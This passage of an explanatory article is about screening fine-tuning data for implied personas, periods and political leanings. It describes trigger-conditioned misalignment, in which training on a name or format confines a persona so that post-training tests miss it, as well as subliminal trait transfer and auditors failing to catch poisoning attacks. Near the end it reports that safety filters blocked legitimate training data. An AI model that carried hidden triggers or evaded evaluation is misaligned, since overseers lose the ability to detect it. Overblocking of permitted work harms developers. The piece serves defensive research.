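The models' activations fit this account. After training only on the German speaker's lists, a model's activations moved slightly towards German whether or not a prompt mentioned Michael. After training on the mixture, they moved about six times as far when the prompt mentioned Michael, and hardly at all when it mentioned other names.

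The account is incomplete. It predicts that telling examples alone never have much effect, but Gemma learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 lists without any ordinary data. Clarke and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 90 examples of a persona were enough on their own to teach it. Adding 3,000 ordinary examples confined the persona to prompts with a trigger and didn't strengthen it.

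That kind of confinement can hide a problem from tests after training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. Less than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when it was told to answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the code in the training data. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless recipes mixed with 20% poisonous fish recipes. That model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

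### Accidental links in real training data

Researchers chose the name Michael as a trigger, but similar links between prompts and behaviour also arise by accident. Murray and colleagues found several in the data for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset, and the trained model sometimes writes unrequested code when a prompt uses formal language. In one maths dataset, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets. Most responses in that dataset use a Python tool that the model can't run. Adding LaTeX to unrelated maths problems made the model imitate the tool 50% more often and lowered its accuracy.

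One of the accidental links concerns the model's identity. Tülu 3 learns who made it from only 220 of about 940,000 prompts, but it sometimes claims that the same institute made other companies' models too. Although these prompts state the identity rather than imply it, they show how small an influential group can be. If a score shifted by one standard deviation on these 220 prompts, its average would have a z of 0.2 over the whole corpus and 15 over the 220 alone.

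About 250 training examples correct false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The trained model also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Such denials became less common when the researchers either removed the corrections or added examples that accept true claims in the same format.

Ordinary examples helped in that experiment but made the effect stronger in the bird-name experiment, because only in the first did they contain the trigger. The true claims have the same format as the false ones, so they weaken the link between the format and the denial. The examples with current bird names don't include the name Michael, which strengthens the link between Michael and the old names. If a screen finds a suspicious group of examples, a developer could therefore try adding ordinary responses to prompts that share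 the group's feature, though Clarke and colleagues did not test this on the bird names.

A developer can look for such links before training with a test from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. If a share p₀ of all responses have some property, and a share p̂ of the n responses to prompts containing a certain word have it, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n]

In the mixture with 20,000 current names, outdated names make up 2.9% of all responses but 100% of the 600 responses to Michael. The difference gives a z-score of about 141, although the evidence is weaker than that because names are repeated.

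In a very large corpus, tiny differences also pass this test. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in a collection of sentence pairs, each pair with one of three labels, and found that even "for" and "to" were significantly linked to a label. After correcting for that many words, if a label were expected 50% of the time but occurred with a word 52.6% of the time, the difference would be significant once the word had appeared about 8,900 times. A developer should therefore look at the size of a difference as well as its z. But small links aren't always harmless. Models trained on this collection were, on average, 8 to 15 percentage points more confident in a label when the input contained a word strongly linked to it than when it contained a weakly linked one.

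### Screening the final mixture

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the rest of the training data can determine whether a subset is harmless. A developer should therefore run the screens on the final mixture as well as on each source.

Statistics for the whole mixture can still miss a small set of outdated names, so the developer should also calculate the statistics for each group of prompts that share a feature, such as the speaker. If δ is 1 and repeated names are ignored, grouping by speaker raises the signal for Michael's examples from 4.2 to 24.5. The developer can also use the groups to choose prompts for testing the trained model. If Michael's group looks unusual, the developer can ask the model general questions under his name, which would reveal a persona that the same questions from Alice would not.

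### Choosing the reference corpus

A group looks unusual only relative to a reference corpus. If that corpus differs from the suspect corpus in some irrelevant way, the difference will create a signal. For example, in *Cross-lingual keyword assignment*, legal and administrative words stand out for most subjects when the reference is general text, but less so when it is the program's own training texts.

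Dates and methods of collection cause less obvious differences between datasets. Research on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a model saw a text during training, has often compared texts published before a model's release with texts published afterwards. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, used a simple classifier that counts words and takes no input from the model. It found strong differences between the two sets of texts in all six datasets they examined, so these differences could have produced the apparent evidence of memorisation. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) adds that small changes in how researchers collect two datasets can be enough to tell them apart, and that outliers may remain distinguishable even after careful matching.

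A screen for an implied period is especially prone to this error. If the reference answers come from 2026 and the corpus being tested is harmless but comes from 2016, it will look slightly old-fashioned throughout. A developer could check for such a mismatch by setting aside the flagged groups and training a classifier on word counts to distinguish the remaining examples from the reference corpus. If the classifier succeeds, the words it relies on may show what is wrong with the comparison.

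A reference corpus can also be too similar to the fine-tuning corpus. Texts on the history of ornithology contain many of Audubon's outdated names, so comparing the bird-name corpus with them would hide the signal. A second batch from the same supplier could hide it completely, because both batches might contain the same telling examples.

Mildenberger considers the same newspaper in different years a suitable comparison, but not poems and short stories by the same author. If both corpora contain several kinds of text, he suggests shuffling documents only within each kind. For a fine-tuning corpus, this would mean comparing code with code and conversations with conversations.

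When the telling examples are a small group, the rest of the corpus is often the best reference to compare them with. James's and Alice's examples have the same format and subject as Michael's, so the outdated names are almost the only difference. The ordinary data that most strengthens the persona therefore also makes it easiest to detect. This comparison isn't possible for the original biography because every answer concerns the same man.

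## How much do these screens cover, and at what cost?

A corpus can imply political views as well as a name or a date, and a screen for people and periods isn't designed to detect those views. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) show in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* that fine-tuning can spread such views to topics well beyond the subject of the training data.

### Political views from economics answers

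Graham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer 200 economics questions from right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced perspectives. The answers are in dry academic prose. The instructions for the right-leaning version, for example, ruled out partisan vocabulary and mentions of parties or politicians. The researchers checked that the answers were defensible and on topic, and every dataset passed OpenAI's moderation.

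They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each version and asked it about other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. A language model scored the leaning of each answer from 0 to 1. The table shows the average shift from the original model, including for datasets like those a company might use.

| Training data | Examples | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 0.186 to the right |
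| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.168 to the left |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.135 to the right |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.131 to the left |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | 0.152 to the left |

The shift even extended to the literal meanings of "left" and "right". In questions such as whether to turn left or right at a fork, the original model chose "right", "clockwise" or a similar option 47% of the time. Training on right-leaning economics raised this to 54%, and training on left-leaning economics lowered it to 42%. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

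The effect was smaller in other conditions. In Gemma-3 12B, the economics data moved answers by only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Mixing in an equal amount of general assistant data halved the left-leaning model's shift, which remained significant in all ten political categories. With the same mix, the right-leaning model's shift was significant in only two. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, which used openly liberal and conservative conversations, found that ideological shifts shrink as questions move further from the training subject. Graham and colleagues also found the largest shifts on ideological subjects, so the two studies differ mainly over how far the effect extends beyond the training subject.

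The screens for people and periods have little evidence to use here, because the economics answers contain no birthplace or family details for a candidate search and their dates and vocabulary are modern. A language model asked who would give all these answers might well propose a free-market economist. Six models from six companies relabelled the answers in a similar dataset about musical taste, along with the options in the test questions, as left or right. They agreed with the researchers in 92% of 3,107 judgements. But the models were told to choose between left and right, while a developer would have to think of asking about political leaning.

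Even a correct description may not cause concern, since a company might want a free-market economist to answer its economics questions. The balanced dataset is even harder to flag because its text has no intended leaning for a reader to find, yet training on it moved GPT-4.1 to the right.

The researchers' own tests have a similar limitation. Graham and colleagues acknowledge in their conference poster that they chose the test subjects by hand and could catch only the shifts they had thought to look for.

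### What each screen can detect

The table compares the screens on five things a corpus might imply. "Measured" means someone has tested the screen, or something close to it, on that kind of fine-tuning data. "Argued" means a calculation or a result from a related task supports the entry.

| Screen | Famous person | Obscure or invented person | Era | Political leaning | Trait with no readable sign |
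|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm filter on each example | argued: misses | argued: misses | argued: misses | measured: misses | measured: misses |
| Linking facts to a person | argued: finds | argued: mostly misses | argued: misses | argued: misses | argued: misses |
| Dates and vocabulary | argued: finds only the period | argued: finds only the period | argued: finds | unknown | argued: misses |
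| Language model reading the corpus | argued: finds | argued: finds some | argued: finds | argued: finds if asked | measured: mostly misses |
| Activations before training | unknown | unknown | argued: finds | unknown | measured: mixed results |
| Asking the trained model who it is and what year it is | measured: finds | argued: finds | measured: finds some | argued: misses | argued: misses |

The only measurements for famous people and eras come from questioning a model after training. The argument for screening before training relies on results such as Wen and Li's, whose models recognised real people from interviews but were never given a fine-tuning corpus.

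The last column covers data such as the number lists that pass on a love of cats to a model trained on them. Of the eight attacks Egler and colleagues tested, their auditor least often detected the one that used number lists written by a misaligned model. When it did flag these lists, it had often mistaken the repeated request to give "just the numbers" for an attempt to break the model's safeguards.

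Knowing where the data came from may help more than reading it. *Subliminal learning across models* describes a key limitation of the original effect, which occurs only when the same model generates the data and learns from it. Graham and colleagues used Claude to write data for GPT-4.1 partly to rule out subliminal learning as an explanation. But *Subliminal learning across models* also discusses conditions under which traits can pass between different models, so using another company's model doesn't remove the risk.

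### The price of reading everything

Reading a corpus with a language model costs little compared with training on it. GPT-5.6 Luna has cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens since 30 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price performance frontier with GPT-5.6*. The more capable GPT-5.6 Terra costs $2 and $12, respectively. These prices change quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports a cut of roughly 80% for Luna.

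The table gives the cost of one reading when each example has 200 tokens and the model writes a record a tenth as long as the text. The training row assumes $25 per million tokens and three passes through the data.

| | 1,000 examples | 100,000 examples | 10 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the corpus | 200,000 | 20 million | 2 billion |
| Counting words and years | almost nothing | almost nothing | almost nothing |
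| Reading with Luna | $0.06 | $6.40 | $640 |
| Reading with Terra | $0.64 | $64 | $6,400 |
| Training | $15 | $1,500 | $150,000 |

On these assumptions, a reading with Luna costs about 0.4% as much as training, and a reading with Terra about 4%. Merging the records would add a little, and a model that reasons at length before answering could add much more. Five readings to check whether the answers agree would cost five times as much. A program that counts a million words a second would process the largest corpus in less than an hour. At the speed Kowal and colleagues measured, projection difference would take about 16 days on one processor.

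Many corpora are small enough for a model to read in full. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends starting with 50 well-made examples, which Terra could read for about two cents. Luna accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, so about 4,600 examples of this length fit in one prompt. Smaller chunks may still work better, because models are bad at combining evidence scattered across long texts.

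Egler and colleagues report that an average audit by their agent cost about $1, while the average fine-tune cost $120. In the $1 audit, the agent only viewed examples and questioned the models. The version that detected 56.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate used more tools and cost more. Combining ten of the simpler audits more than doubled the detection rate, but would cost at least $10, or about a twelfth of the price of training.

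### What a sample misses

For a very large corpus, a developer might read only a random sample. If a share ε of the examples are telling, the chance that m random rows include at least one is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ

With ε = 1%, a sample of 150 rows contains a telling example 78% of the time. That may be enough if one example reveals the implied identity or era, as "Arctic Yager" might to an ornithologist. One fact from the Hitler biography would reveal nothing, and Llama needed about six facts before half of its answers matched him. The chance that 150 rows contain at least five telling examples is about 2%.

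| Rows read | At least one telling example | At least five |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 21% | almost 0% |
| 150 | 78% | 2% |
| 500 | 99% | 56% |
| 800 | almost 100% | 90% |

The table's top line describes an auditor that spends all 24 turns of an average $1 audit viewing rows.

The size of the corpus hardly affects these chances, so sampling from ten million examples costs about the same as sampling from 100,000. Reading 800 rows with Terra costs about 32 cents, excluding output. But if only 0.1% of the examples hint at the identity or era, the developer needs about 8,000 rows for the same chance of finding five. The reader also has to notice the connection between those five among thousands of ordinary answers.

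Sampling from groups works better when the revealing examples share a source or speaker. Taking 20 rows from each of 500 groups produces 10,000 rows, which Terra could read for about $4. If one group consists entirely of facts about Newton, Terra would read 20 of them together.

### Why most flags would be wrong

A provider that screens every customer's corpus will mostly see acceptable ones. If a share π of corpora are problematic, the share of flags that are correct is

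precision = π·TPR / [π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR]

where TPR is the detection rate and FPR the false positive rate. Suppose one corpus in 1,000 is problematic and the screen performs like Egler and colleagues' best auditor at a 1% false positive rate. Among 100,000 corpora, it flags 56 of the 100 problematic ones and 999 of the 99,900 acceptable ones. Only about 5% of its flags are correct, and it misses 44 problematic corpora.

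The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate. If one corpus in 100 were problematic, about 36% of flags would be correct. The base rate might be higher among customers a provider already suspects, and lower at a company that writes its own training data.

If one corpus in 1,000 is unacceptable, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.056%, with no loss of detection, for half of the flags to be correct. If a screen raises no false alarms on n independent acceptable corpora, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is as low as 0.056% would therefore take over 5,000 acceptable corpora, and Egler and colleagues had five.

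Low precision matters less if a flag only leads to a closer look. In this example, a reviewer would examine about 19 flagged corpora to find one real problem, which is tolerable at 15 minutes each, but automatically rejecting all 19 customers would be much worse.

### Museum characters, archives and single authors

Many acceptable corpora imply a person or a period. A museum might fine-tune a model to answer visitors as a Victorian housekeeper. A historical society might use thousands of letters from the 1850s to build an assistant for its archive, and a newspaper might use one columnist's articles to teach a house style. A screen that correctly detected the person or period in any of these corpora would flag it just as it would flag a mistake.

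In a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer describes one such project, which uses a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 to create characters. The customer found that prompts and retrieved documents weren't enough to produce a consistent personality.

Even a screen that detected every implied person or period without error would raise these false alarms. If 2% of corpora imply one on purpose and 0.1% do so in a way that would surprise their developer, the screen would flag both kinds, and again only about 5% of its flags would reveal a problem.

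The screens don't show what the developer intended, so a provider could ask customers to describe the character they want and compare it with the one the corpus implies. The museum's corpus would pass if the museum had declared a Victorian housekeeper, but a customer-service corpus that implied the same character without declaring it would fail. The museum should still test the trained model's opinions, because it may want Victorian speech without Victorian views on race.

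For the archive, the implied speaker depends on where the letters appear. If they are in the prompts and a modern assistant explains them in the responses, the corpus implies a modern speaker, but a count of old words over the whole file would still flag it. If the letters are the responses, the corpus does imply a speaker from the 1850s. The screen should therefore calculate its statistics separately for prompts and responses.

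Existing safety filters also block legitimate work. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) reports that Microsoft's service rejected training data for violence, although the organisation needed those examples to build a classifier. Another developer, in the OpenAI forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, could not train on a file even though OpenAI's public moderation model had flagged nothing in it at a very strict threshold. Egler and colleagues' auditor gave high risk scores to a dataset about proteins and disease because it misclassified the answers as false medical information.

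A developer can correct a mistake more easily if the screen shows the evidence for its result. Microsoft's sample rejection message lists only categories such as "violence" and "self-harm". A persona screen could report the proposed identity, the examples that support it and the number of examples that don't fit.

### Screening in stages

A cheap screen can narrow down the work for an expensive one. The developer would start with counts, use a language model next and leave the remaining cases to people:

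1. Count years, outdated words and repeated facts about the speaker. Calculate these for the whole corpus and for each source, speaker and prompt format, and compare them with ordinary data.
2. Have a language model read the whole corpus if it is small. If it is large, have the model read a sample from every group and more rows from the groups with unusual counts. Ask it for an implied identity, period and set of opinions, with evidence.
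3. Repeat the reading with a more capable model if the description differs from the intended character. Check the description on examples that the first model did not see.
4. Give a person the intended character, the proposed one and the examples on both sides. The reviewer can approve the corpus, ask for changes or choose questions for testing the trained model.

The counts should not decide which corpora the language model reads. The Hitler biography can imply an identity without unusual words or dates, so the counts could easily miss it. Having the model read 1,000 examples costs six cents, so skipping that step saves almost nothing. Counts are more useful for choosing which parts of a ten-million-example corpus to read closely.

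Screening in stages reduces the work spent on false alarms but also misses some problematic corpora. The table shows results for 100,000 corpora of 1,000 examples each, 100 of them problematic. The rates are invented: Luna flags 80% of problematic corpora and 5% of the others, and Terra keeps 70% of the problematic corpora it receives and 10% of the others.

| Stage | Problematic corpora received | Other corpora received | Cost |
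|---|---|---|---|
| Reading with Luna | 100 | 99,900 | about $6,400 |
| Second reading with Terra | 80 | 4,995 | about $3,200 |
| Human review, 15 minutes each | 56 | about 500 | about 139 hours |

Reading everything with Terra would cost about $64,000. The two-step version costs less than a sixth of that, and about 10% of the corpora that reach a person are problematic. But it misses 44 of the 100 problematic corpora, because detection rates multiply across stages.

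The calculation also assumes that Terra gives useful new evidence about the corpora Luna flags. But the two models may make the same mistakes, particularly on legitimate historical material. Giving Terra the developer's stated purpose would add information that isn't in the text.

Human reviewers can also struggle to predict what training on a dataset will do. In Ye and colleagues' study, machine-learning researchers barely beat chance at naming the effect a dataset was chosen for. Reviewers are better placed to judge whether the quoted evidence supports the proposed author and whether the customer wanted that author. Testing the trained model can show the effects of training more directly.

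### Asking the trained model

After training, a developer can ask the model who it is, where it was born and what year it is. This tests what the model adopted, which the developer can't establish by reading the corpus. It worked well for the model trained on the Hitler biography. Asking costs cents, but the developer has to pay for training first.

A few questions can miss a persona that appears only occasionally. If it appears in 5% of answers, it will be absent from all of 20 independent answers 36% of the time, and the developer needs about 60 answers to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. Repeating one question may not help, because the persona might appear only in answers on other subjects.

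Collecting more answers also won't reveal a persona that appears only with a trigger the developer never uses, such as the name Michael in the bird-name mixture. The test should therefore include any names or formats that stand out in the counts.

The questions also have to cover the right trait. A model trained on right-leaning economics would probably still answer as an AI assistant in the present day. Domingues and colleagues tested models with 3,202 questions about eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely across the eight. None of the eight is a false identity or date, so a model could do well on the whole benchmark and still give the current year as 1850.

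For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with acceptable responses, and these controls showed almost no misalignment. A developer could usefully do the same with modern answers to the bird questions. If both models gave the wrong year, the old names would not be the cause.

Another option is a cheap preview before training. Graham and colleagues put five random training examples in a prompt as the model's past answers, then asked the test questions. They repeated this with five different samples. At Terra's prices, a preview with 20 questions per sample, 200-token examples and 100-token answers would cost about 30 cents.

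The preview usually showed the direction of the political shift but not its full size, recovering most of the shift on economics questions and much less on other subjects. Fine-tuning sometimes had a large effect where prompting had none. On data from another study, which trains models to claim consciousness, the preview produced such claims 27.4% of the time, compared with 31.5% for the fine-tuned model. On insecure code, the preview produced no broad misalignment, although fine-tuning on such code does.

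A preview should therefore work on the biography, since a handful of facts in a prompt changed Llama's apparent identity. It would have missed the bird names, because even 90 of them in a prompt had almost no effect. Developers can act on a positive result, but they shouldn't assume a dataset is safe because a preview finds nothing.

### What providers check in late 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft check fine-tuned models for harmful content, but none of the categories they list covers the identity or era a model adopts.

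OpenAI screens training files and tests each trained model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, illicit advice and propaganda. It blocks a model if too many answers in one category fail. A model that expressed Hitler's views might fail the tests for hate or propaganda, but one that answered as Isaac Newton should pass all 13. OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests as well.

Microsoft screens training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and checks them for the same kinds of content. Customers can't change the thresholds.

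Other companies describe their rules more generally. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that Amazon may use automated systems to detect violations of its terms. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) sets conditions for using its models and modified versions of them, including through Tinker, its fine-tuning platform. A developer who trains an open model on their own computers has no provider to check the data.

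OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, only organisations that have recently used a fine-tuned model have been able to start training jobs, and they will lose that option on 6 January 2027. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and all its fine-tuned versions eight days later. Researchers who want to test a screen against GPT-4.1 models with the Hitler and 19th-century personas therefore have about a month left to train them on OpenAI's platform.
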